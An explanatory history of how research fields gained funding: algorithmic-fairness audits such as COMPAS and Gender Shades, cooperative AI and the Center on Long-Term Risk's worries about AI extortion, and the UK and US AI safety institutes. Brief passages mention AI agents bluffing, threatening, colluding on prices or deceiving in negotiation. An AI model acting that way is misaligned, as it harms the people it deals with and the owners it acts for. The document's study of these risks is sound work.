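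ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes its reporters' method. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when booked into jail, and COMPAS turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores up to 4 as low risk. The county mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. They matched those assessed before trial to criminal records by name and date of birth. A check of 400 matches suggested a little under 4% were wrong.

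The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants. Reoffending meant a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court hearings.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score among those with no new arrest (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
| Low score among those with a new arrest (false negatives) | 28% | 48% |
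| New arrest among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. When the reporters controlled for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending in a separate model, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive such a score.

Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, rejected the conclusion. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that the reporters ignored differences in base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. The company held that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone, and COMPAS roughly met that standard, as the last row of the table shows. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also argued that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show that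 COMPAS was racially biased. Christopher Lowenkamp, who worked for the administration of the federal courts, had also co-written a study of 34,000 federal offenders. It found that Black offenders had higher average scores on a different tool, but did not attribute the gap to bias.

Both sides had their arithmetic broadly right, because the two standards of fairness conflict. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *m* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and *v* the share of people with a medium or high score who do reoffend. In a group of size 1, the score correctly flags *p*(1 − *m*) people. For each of them it wrongly flags (1 − *v*)/*v* others. Dividing the wrongly flagged by everyone who does not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false-positive rate:

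false-positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × (1 − *m*)

Suppose COMPAS had been equally reliable for Black and white defendants, with the figures for all defendants together applying to each group. In each, 61% of those flagged as high risk would have reoffended, and 37% of those who reoffended would not have been flagged. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, the false-positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26% respectively. On this calculation, the difference in reoffending rates accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap that ProPublica reported. Within months, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and a separate team that included the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved versions of the general result that, when reoffending rates differ between groups, no imperfect score of practical use can equalise all of these measures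 at once.

That leaves a moral choice about which errors matter most. A judge wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a person who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of being jailed by mistake, which was higher for Black defendants. The base rates are also open to question because they count arrests, and the police may arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. ProPublica quotes researchers who had studied another risk score and raised a similar possibility.

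The reporters made one significant mistake, which Barenstein (2019) identified in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*. They kept some reoffenders in the sample whom its two-year cutoff should have excluded. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changes the share of flagged people who reoffend, but it has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the article's main finding still holds.

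In 2006, ten years before ProPublica's analysis, Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army published a similar finding. He studied 532 men in a work-release programme and reported that a different risk score wrongly classified 42.7% of the African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men. ProPublica later borrowed his method. His study did not start a field, so measuring the harm was evidently not enough. By 2016 reporters could present thousands of cases along with individual defendants, and civil-rights groups and computer scientists were ready to use the result.

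### "Gender Shades"

Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested software that predicts a person's sex from a photograph. The usual test collections could hide failures on dark skin, because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. For *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), they built a more balanced collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries with many women in parliament and populations near either end of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale.

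In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The error rates were:

| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that reported only overall accuracy could have called its product ready for sale. Photo quality might have explained the differences in accuracy between groups, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed the South African portraits separately, because they were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker people. The differences remained, and all of Microsoft's errors in the South African set were on darker women.

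The companies received the findings on 19 December 2017, about seven weeks before *The New York Times* reported them. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs within about six months of receiving the findings. When auditors repeated the test in August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, instead of 17%, because it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

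The auditors also tested products from two companies that the original study had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and the product from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%. This suggests that public naming put pressure on the other three companies to improve, although nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017 and they may have been improving too. The named companies may also have tuned their products to this kind of portrait. The US standards institute NIST later examined 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

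Civil-rights groups cited *Gender Shades* in letters to companies, and San Francisco and several other cities restricted or banned official use of face recognition. During the June 2020 protests for racial equity, IBM left the market, Amazon suspended sales to the police for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to them until Congress passed a law. The protests determined the timing, but campaigners already had figures from the *Gender Shades* audit, which IBM and Microsoft had both referred to when they announced their improved products.

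### The 2017 fund and the new institutes

In January 2017, between the two studies, Omidyar Network (the philanthropy of eBay's founder), the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the Knight Foundation and others created a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, based at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. This was eight months after *Machine Bias* was published, but the timing does not show that the article persuaded the donors. The fund also covered much more than discrimination.

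New organizations also formed at about this time. Buolamwini had founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016, and it later combined audits of commercial software with public campaigns. In 2017 Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker opened the AI Now Institute at New York University to study the social effects of AI. The December workshop became a full conference, FAT*, in February 2018. In a press release, the organizers announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and more than 450 participants, and listed the new fund, the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook among the sponsors (ACM FAccT, 2018). The conference joined the ACM, the main professional association for computing, in 2019 and took the name ACM FAccT after its 2020 meeting.

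Luminate, which grew out of Omidyar Network, also gave Upturn $750,000 over three years for its general costs, as Ahmed reported on Luminate's website. By early 2018 the cause had several organisations, paid staff and repeated grants from independent donors. It had become a funded field within about five years of Ford's first grant to Upturn, at nearly the same time as research on misaligned AI.

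Civil-rights groups and the Ford Foundation acted before the best-known measurements appeared. The groups could act early because the harm was familiar. American law already prohibited discrimination in hiring, housing and lending, and the groups had decades of experience documenting it. Ford did not have to estimate when a new technology would arrive, as Karnofsky did, or find out whether experts who had stayed silent had a rebuttal. Opponents could challenge the COMPAS figures, but only with the same public records, and within a few years anyone could see whether a particular prediction had come true.

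The COMPAS dispute also gave computer scientists a problem they could state in an equation, much as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did for misalignment. One of the best-paper awards at the first conference went to a study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Some members later regretted this emphasis. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) analysed the 224 papers from the first four conferences and concluded that quantitative work on fairness had displaced discussion of policy and governance. They also surveyed people connected with the conference, who generally thought it had less practical influence than they had hoped. Only 60 of the 918 people they emailed replied, so the survey may mostly reflect those with strong opinions.

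### Company researchers and Gebru's dismissal

Technology company employees took part from early on. Microsoft Research's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* describes a talk by its researcher Hanna Wallach at the 2014 workshop. The founder of Data & Society, danah boyd, also worked at Microsoft Research. ACM FAccT's *2019 Committees* lists her as a co-chair of that year's conference. Crawford was at Microsoft Research too when she and Whittaker, then at Google, started AI Now.

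These people helped build the academic side of the field, but their employers were not decisive in creating it. Ford had funded work on the subject since 2013, and the civil-rights coalition had published its principles before the workshop met. Most of the early company researchers also held fairly academic posts, at firms that were not yet frontier labs. The companies' dedicated ethics teams grew later, once the subject had become embarrassing for them. Gebru joined Google in 2018, after *Gender Shades*, and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell.

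In 2020 Gebru and co-authors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including the prejudices the models absorb from their training text. Google's managers told her to withdraw it or remove the employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and on 2 December Google ended her employment immediately. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. More than a thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest, and the company dismissed Mitchell two months later.

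Exactly a year after leaving, Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from Ford, MacArthur and other foundations. Her dismissal prompted the creation of this one organisation, but the field already had funding. It also changed how a company job affected a researcher's standing. Outsiders may take misalignment more seriously when a lab hires someone to study it, but an auditor of commercial software who joins one of the vendors has a conflict of interest. Laufer and colleagues found that some of their respondents shared this worry and thought the conference's ties to industry were too close.

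### Humanity AI

Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network also belong to Humanity AI, the coalition of ten foundations that pledged $500 million. It started in October 2025, and the Associated Press described its aim as reducing developers' control over AI. The pledge includes grants that each foundation makes separately. A smaller pooled fund has its own staff and makes awards in the coalition's name.

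The pooled fund made its first awards, worth $8 million, on 12 May 2026 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). Ten organisations received $500,000 each, according to the Ford Foundation's list, including AI Now, DAIR and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on digital civil rights. The remaining $3 million went to a project led by Data & Society that will hold public discussions about AI in libraries. These awards and the $10 million set aside for an open call amount to less than 4% of the coalition's pledge, though including the members' separate grants would raise the figure.

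Discrimination is now one subject among many for these donors. The MacArthur Foundation lists the coalition's priorities as democracy, education, culture, labour and security, and mentions automated decisions about credit under security. AI Now's grant is for work on labour, climate and government. Humanity AI (2026) announced its open call on 10 September and closed it on 21 October. The call offered $75,000 to $1 million for projects in education, labour or the arts. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) invites audits of AI systems but requires the affected communities to lead them, and excludes projects that are mainly research. A new study of COMPAS would not qualify, because criminal justice is not one of the call's subjects.

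## Cooperative AI

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems that act for different people can avoid conflict and reach agreements that benefit all sides. Two companies might each send an AI agent to negotiate a contract, or two governments might rely on AI advisers during a crisis. Even if both systems are aligned, meaning that each does exactly what its owner wants, they could still end up in a damaging fight. A single donor committed $15 million to cooperative AI five months after the paper that defined the field, whereas work on algorithmic bias had funding from several foundations almost from the start.

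### How capable agents fail to agree

Suppose two companies want their products to work together, and each has an AI agent choose between two technical standards, X and Y. Company A already uses X and company B already uses Y, so each would save money if the other switched. The agents choose at the same moment, and the companies gain nothing unless the choices match. Game theorists call this kind of game Bach or Stravinsky, after two friends who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. The gains here are in millions of dollars:

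| | B's agent chooses X | B's agent chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent chooses X | A gains 3, B gains 2 | Both gain 0 |
| A's agent chooses Y | Both gain 0 | A gains 2, B gains 3 |

If each agent holds out for its own company's standard, both companies get nothing, although either agreement would have given each at least $2 million. Holding out can still make sense, because an agent that does so gets its company's standard whenever the other gives way. The agents could also choose at random, with odds such that neither could gain by changing its behaviour. A's agent would choose X three times in five, and B's agent Y three times in five. Their choices would match in only 12 cases out of 25, so each company would gain an average of $1.2 million. If the agents had agreed beforehand to toss a coin and abide by the result, each company could have expected $2.5 million.

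More intelligent agents would face the same difficulty, because both agreements are reasonable and nothing in the game favours one over the other. The agents need a shared rule for choosing, and developers who train their systems separately may not supply one. Jesse Clifton described a test of this in a March 2021 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group in London. The researchers used LOLA, a training method in which each agent considers how its moves will change what the other learns. Agents from separate training runs cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome. In a repeated Bach or Stravinsky game, they often got results that were worse for both than an available agreement.

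Clifton lists several other ways intelligent agents could come into conflict. They may bluff about how hard they are willing to fight, or be unable to make a promise the other side can rely on. One may mistake a harmless act for an attack and retaliate. An agent may also have learned to want to hurt others, which is the only one of these cases that has to involve a failure of alignment.

One objection is that very capable systems will work out how to cooperate without help, since cooperation is usually in their interest. Clifton accepts much of this, and agrees that people with trustworthy AI assistants would be better able to solve the problem than people are now. But alignment could fail before anyone has such assistants, and competition could leave little time to use them. Clifton also acknowledges that some very capable people think catastrophic conflict between AI systems is less likely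 than CLR does.

### Two groups working on the same subject

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) came to the subject through s-risks. Its staff worried that an AI system might try to extort something by threatening to cause suffering on a vast scale, then carry out the threat when its target refused. Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set out technical work that might prevent such outcomes. CLR dates the agenda to January 2020 on its website, though an earlier review by its staff puts it at the end of 2019.

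Another group was already writing *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which dates its first draft to August 2019. Allan Dafoe worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and most of the co-authors worked at DeepMind. They finished the paper on 15 December 2020 for a workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS.

The paper defines the field as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It divides the necessary skills into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments and building institutions. Many of its examples come from traffic. A self-driving car might let another car into its lane only if the other commits to moving on, and the cars would need a way to make that commitment believable. A higher-stakes example is pandemic preparedness, where countries would gain from pooling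 supplies but might break their agreements in a crisis.

Dafoe and colleagues chose the name "Cooperative AI" over labels such as "multi-agent AI" and "game theory" because these describe a method but not its social purpose. They compared cooperation with safety and fairness, which had become recognised areas of AI research partly because their names state a goal. They also wanted a narrow definition because they feared the term would otherwise come to cover anything people considered beneficial.

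### Dating the $15 million

The money came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), now called Macroscopic Ventures. The nonprofit was founded in 2019 and renamed itself Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million in assets, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* (2023).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2019 | Dafoe and colleagues write their first draft |
| Winter of 2019–20 | CLR publishes Clifton's agenda |
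| December 2020 | CLR plans to start recommending grants to CERR |
| 15 December 2020 | Dafoe and colleagues finish *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* |
| 4 May 2021 | A commentary in *Nature* announces the Cooperative AI Foundation and CERR's $15 million |
| September 2021 | CERR commits $3 million to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University |

CERR almost certainly committed the $15 million after the long paper appeared. Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) were already advising CERR in 2020, but they had not yet begun recommending grants, according to CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. A year later, CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* listed the $15 million among the grants CERR had made partly on their advice. CERR therefore probably decided between December 2020 and early May 2021, although it could have discussed the idea earlier.

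The *Nature* commentary announced the donor's decision, so it can't have persuaded the donor. Three of the people who wrote it (Dafoe, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz) were also on the list of prospective trustees that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in 2021. So were Dario Amodei, who had just co-founded Anthropic, and Ruairi Donnelly, who chaired CLR's board. The commentary gave the new foundation a prominent launch and introduced readers to the field and its funding at the same time.

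*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* may have influenced the decision, since it gave CERR a respectable field to support. But before the paper appeared, CERR's advisers at CLR had concluded on their own that the subject mattered. Three of them then formed the team that set up the foundation. Lewis Hammond, an Oxford doctoral student who had spent the summer of 2021 as a fellow at CLR, joined them and later became the foundation's research director.

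### From suffering to game theory

The surrogate goal is an idea that can be traced from CLR into academic computer science. Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann developed it while thinking about threats. Designers make an agent care about something harmless, such as whether a certain button stays unpressed. If the agent reacts to threats to press the button exactly as it would to threats against what it really values, an extortionist can threaten to press the button instead. Nobody suffers if that threat is carried out.

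Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, then both at Duke University, turned this into a mathematical framework called safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that is certain to leave no player worse off than if everyone had played the original game in their usual way. Computer scientists can work on the framework without holding any opinion about suffering in the distant future. Oesterheld and Conitzer presented it at the same NeurIPS workshop for which Dafoe and colleagues had written their paper. The following year, CERR's $3 million went to a new laboratory under Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* named the laboratory as the recipient of the foundation's first major grant, of $500,000.

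The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had wanted academic partners. In December 2020 its staff planned to "build a field around bargaining in artificial learners" using game theory and machine learning. They were also looking into founding a university institute, which they thought would carry more prestige than an independent group. CLR had another reason to prefer language that didn't mention suffering. It wrote in a footnote to its 2021 report that it thought drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful and that it kept much of its research unpublished. That year CLR staff and Dafoe co-wrote a paper on how AI systems might disagree about what counts as fair, and two NeurIPS workshops accepted it.

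The size of the gifts also suggests that the academic version was easier to fund. CERR gave CLR about $1.24 million in 2021, less than a tenth of what it promised the new foundation, although the larger sum covered several years. CERR's directors did not have to persuade professors that s-risks were important, because the professors valued the same research for other reasons.

Cooperative AI was already an academic programme when CLR helped to direct a large gift towards it, not a more acceptable name that CLR invented for its own concern. In the March 2021 post, Clifton cited the Cooperative AI agenda as an example of work that had motives other than reducing s-risks. The dates support Clifton, because Dafoe and colleagues had a draft months before CLR published its agenda. They also drew on decades of research on multi-agent systems, including a 1997 paper in which Sarit Kraus argued for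 studying agents whose interests partly conflict. CLR did, however, translate some of its own ideas for academics.

Cooperative AI had an easier start among academics than misalignment had before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, because game theorists already had journals, conferences and standard examples. But academics may not choose to work on the parts of the subject that matter most to a donor worried about threats. Some of their results could even help an extortionist, since methods that let a system commit to keeping a promise can also let it commit to carrying out a threat. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore tries to favour skills that raise everyone's welfare over those equally useful for deception or coercion. One of its later grants went to Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to measure how well AI systems can coerce others, which is close to CLR's original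 worry.

### Grants, contests and fellowships

The foundation spent almost nothing in 2022. These figures come from the Charity Commission's *Financial history*:

| Year | Income | Spending | Grants to institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £2.42 million | £0.09 million | none |
| 2023 | £1.97 million | £2.35 million | £1.80 million |
| 2024 | £2.37 million | £1.73 million | £0.75 million |

By the end of 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) listed twelve grants totaling roughly $3.1 million. All went to university researchers, and none of the grant summaries mentions s-risks. At Stanford, Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh received $500,000 to study how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another. Researchers at the University of Washington and Berkeley received $450,000 to test how language models negotiate and deceive. Joseph Halpern of Cornell is trying to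 define what it means for several agents to share an intention.

The Cooperative AI Foundation had more money than good proposals to fund. It had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research in 2024 if it found enough suitable projects. It received more than 350 applications that year and funded three, for £657,000, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). Two more were awaiting revision, and the foundation still held £2.7 million at the end of the year. The low funding rate could also mean that its guidelines were too vague, and it made them more specific for 2025.

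The foundation also tried to increase the supply of researchers. It ran a contest at NeurIPS in 2023, in which 117 teams built agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners while pursuing their own goals. A second contest, in 2024, used language models in text-based worlds similar to role-playing games. It attracted 197 participants and 878 entries, only 15 of which beat the best agent the organisers supplied for comparison. A new doctoral fellowship drew 150 applications that autumn, and the foundation chose 16 fellows, eight of them with full funding. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025) cautioned that it was too early to judge the long-term effect of such programmes.

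In February 2025 the foundation published its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), which sorts the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents that want the same thing may fail to coordinate, as two drivers do when they swerve the same way. Collusion is cooperation at somebody else's expense, and one of the report's case studies concerns pricing algorithms in the German petrol market. The report puts more effort into explaining the dangers than the 2020 agenda by Clifton, one of its co-authors, which proposed research directions. The foundation presented an early version of the report during the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for AI, and the drafters adopted most of the foundation's proposed additions on multi-agent risks in later versions.

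Researchers now cite this literature when they study current products. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), which investigates why groups of AI agents can behave less safely than a single agent, cites the 2020 paper, the *Nature* commentary and the 2025 report. Companies had begun to deploy such groups by then, so the problem was no longer only a forecast.

### One donor or several

Until the end of 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation depended almost entirely on CERR and its successors. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) shows that Polaris supplied about 99% of its income that year, and the share in 2024 was about the same. By the end of 2021, CERR had promised $18 million to the foundation and Carnegie Mellon, well above the $10 million marker. The cause therefore had the budget of a funded field, but its funding was insecure because it did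 not yet have repeated grants from more than one source.

The board also includes an employee of the donor. Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, became a trustee in June 2025, when Donnelly left. According to the 2024 accounts, Macroscopic committed $11.4 million over four years. If those years began in 2022, the first year with recorded income, the commitment ended in 2025. However, the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026) still lists conflict and cooperative AI among Macroscopic's priorities.

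Other funders joined in 2026. On 11 June the Cooperative AI Foundation opened a call worth up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the UK research agency ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers up to $1 million per project for research on large populations of agents that belong to different owners. Applicants could propose projects such as simulated marketplaces for testing agents or ways to monitor agents after release. The partners planned to announce winners in the autumn. Separately, the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* invited proposals until 31 October on cooperation and mutual monitoring among many agents, with typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000.

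Google DeepMind is only partly an independent source. Several of its researchers wrote the 2020 paper, it helped with the 2023 contest, and Dafoe, who chaired the foundation until May 2025, now works there. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA played no comparable part in the field's early history, so their decision to join is better evidence that outsiders find the problem important. But they became interested after AI agents had spread, so it is hard to tell how much the foundation's work persuaded them.

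The field no longer depends on one donor, because DeepMind and universities employ many of its researchers and several funders now invite proposals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's own position is less clear. Its next round of doctoral fellowships, which closes on 20 December 2026, no longer covers tuition and living costs. The *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* instead offers $7,000 a year for computing and conferences, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants, so new students will need to find their main funding elsewhere.

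## Government AI safety institutes after ChatGPT

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and study how to make them safer. No country had one when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but Britain and the United States had each announced one within a year. ChatGPT's release was one of the most publicised product launches in the history of computing, whereas cooperative AI gained most of its money with little public attention. The institutes are the clearest case of public money following a triggering event, although the first of that money was mainly for something other than safety.

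### From a chatbot to a summit

ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser talk to a language model, and by a widely repeated estimate it had 100 million users within two months. On 13 March 2023, in a review of its foreign and defence policy, the British government announced a taskforce on such models. OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, the next day. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference eight years earlier, asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory stopped, but the institute had also used the letter to ask governments for new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and public money for safety research.

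British ministers announced the AI taskforce nine days before the letter appeared, so the letter cannot have given them the idea. ChatGPT is a more likely source. UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce* presented the plan as a response to interest in, and concerns about, ChatGPT and Google's rival chatbot Bard. The £100 million that the government gave the taskforce on 24 April can look like a response to the letter, and IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* mentioned the two together.

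The UK's Foundation Model Taskforce originally had a largely economic purpose. In the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers promised "sovereign" national capabilities and said they would spend the money on infrastructure for AI models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots expected within six months. They also promised work on safety and reliability, mostly to give businesses and the public enough confidence to adopt the technology. In *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, a forum post written the next day, Pieters (2023) judged that the main motive was economic growth.

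The emphasis changed over the next two months. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ministers could now see from the signatures that prominent experts took the risk seriously. Karnofsky had counted the lack of such support against MIRI in 2012.

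That month the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety. He also chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce, whose funding ministers had announced for sovereign capability. Hogarth worried about catastrophe from AI and had argued in the *Financial Times* in April that the race to build "God-like AI" should slow down. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak said the country owed it to its children and grandchildren to make sure AI develops safely.

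The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, including misuse and problems of control (quoted in Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The governments also commissioned an international scientific report on those risks, and Bengio and colleagues wrote its second edition. The British taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI.

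### Kingdon's three streams

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation for why governments suddenly act on ideas they have ignored for years. He drew on interviews with officials, lobbyists and researchers who worked on American health and transport policy. His multiple-streams model describes three largely independent processes.

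In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they should deal with, perhaps because of a new statistic or a plane crash. In the policy stream, specialists write proposals and criticise one another's, often long before anybody in power is interested. The proposals that survive are usually affordable, workable and compatible with officials' values. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of minister and shifts in the public mood. A new policy becomes likely when all three streams come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. These windows soon close, so a proposal that is ready has an advantage over a better one that needs another year. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who invest time and reputation in a proposal while they wait for a problem to attach it to.

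Political conditions in Britain favoured a taskforce. Sunak had taken office five weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and in February 2023 he created a department for science and technology. He could fund a taskforce without passing a law. His officials modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and had it report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired the research agency ARIA, advised on setting it up and later helped prepare the summit. He and Hogarth fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs fairly well, since they connected a government that wanted to lead in AI with researchers who wanted it tested.

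Kingdon's model is easy to fit to any success, because a historian who knows the outcome can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a willing politician. It is harder to apply to the United States Congress, whose members also saw ChatGPT and heard many of the same proposals. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful models, but Congress never did. Kingdon's defenders could say that the politics stream was missing, but that explains little unless someone could have identified the gap beforehand. The model's claim that proposals come before the event is easier to check.

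### What existed before November 2022

The idea that governments should test AI systems was at least a year old when ChatGPT was released. Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments measure for themselves what AI systems can do and how they affect society. In September 2021, British ministers wrote in their National AI Strategy that they took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously, but they attached no budget to that statement.

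A US law that took effect in January 2021 required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST circulated drafts during 2022 and published the final version two months after ChatGPT's release. NIST already had people working on the subject when the White House wanted an agency to host a safety institute.

| | Before ChatGPT | By the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| British public money | £2.3 billion for AI of all kinds since 2014, but no body dedicated to testing frontier models | £100 million for the taskforce and about £900 million for computing |
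| British policy | One sentence on misaligned AI in a national strategy | A summit, an international declaration and an institute |
| American policy | NIST drafts a voluntary risk framework | NIST houses a safety institute |
| Proposals | Whittlestone and Clark ask governments to measure AI systems | Both institutes plan to test frontier models |
| People | Private donors support small research and training groups | Governments hire from these groups or consult them |

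Some items in the right-hand column were not responses to ChatGPT. The £900 million for a supercomputer and a research facility followed a review of Britain's computing needs that ministers had ordered earlier in 2022. NIST would have finished its framework anyway. The dedicated institutes are different, because neither government had planned to fund one, and Britain went from an announcement to a £100 million budget in six weeks.

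ChatGPT's release explains how quickly governments funded the institutes, and how much they gave, better than it explains what the institutes did with the money. Many politicians in 2023 worried about cheating in schools, false news and lost jobs, but the institutes concentrated on dangerous capabilities in frontier models, which was the concern of specialists who already had a programme of work. Even without ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022, might have caused similar alarm a few months later.

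Private donors had paid for much of this preparation. Open Philanthropy had supported the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began in Oxford, and it gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million the month ChatGPT was released. It also provided the first $2.9 million for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, federal departments and think tanks. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, Horizon's founders argued that lawmakers had already failed to keep up with social media and the gig economy.

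The same groups still supply staff. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists the British institute and the US Senate among the places people from its programmes went that year.

### The dispute over donor-funded staff

In October 2023, two and a half weeks before the summit, the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon wrote that the fellows might push the risk of an AI apocalypse to the top of the agenda at the expense of other worries, and might favour leading AI companies with ties to the same network. Other outlets repeated the findings in stronger terms. Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune, called the influence covert.

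Deborah Raji, a researcher who had worked with Buolamwini on the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so licences would entrench existing monopolies. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that his organisation and Horizon were separate. He said Horizon's founders had begun the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He also denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article in The New American, a right-wing magazine hostile to the network, reports both sides.

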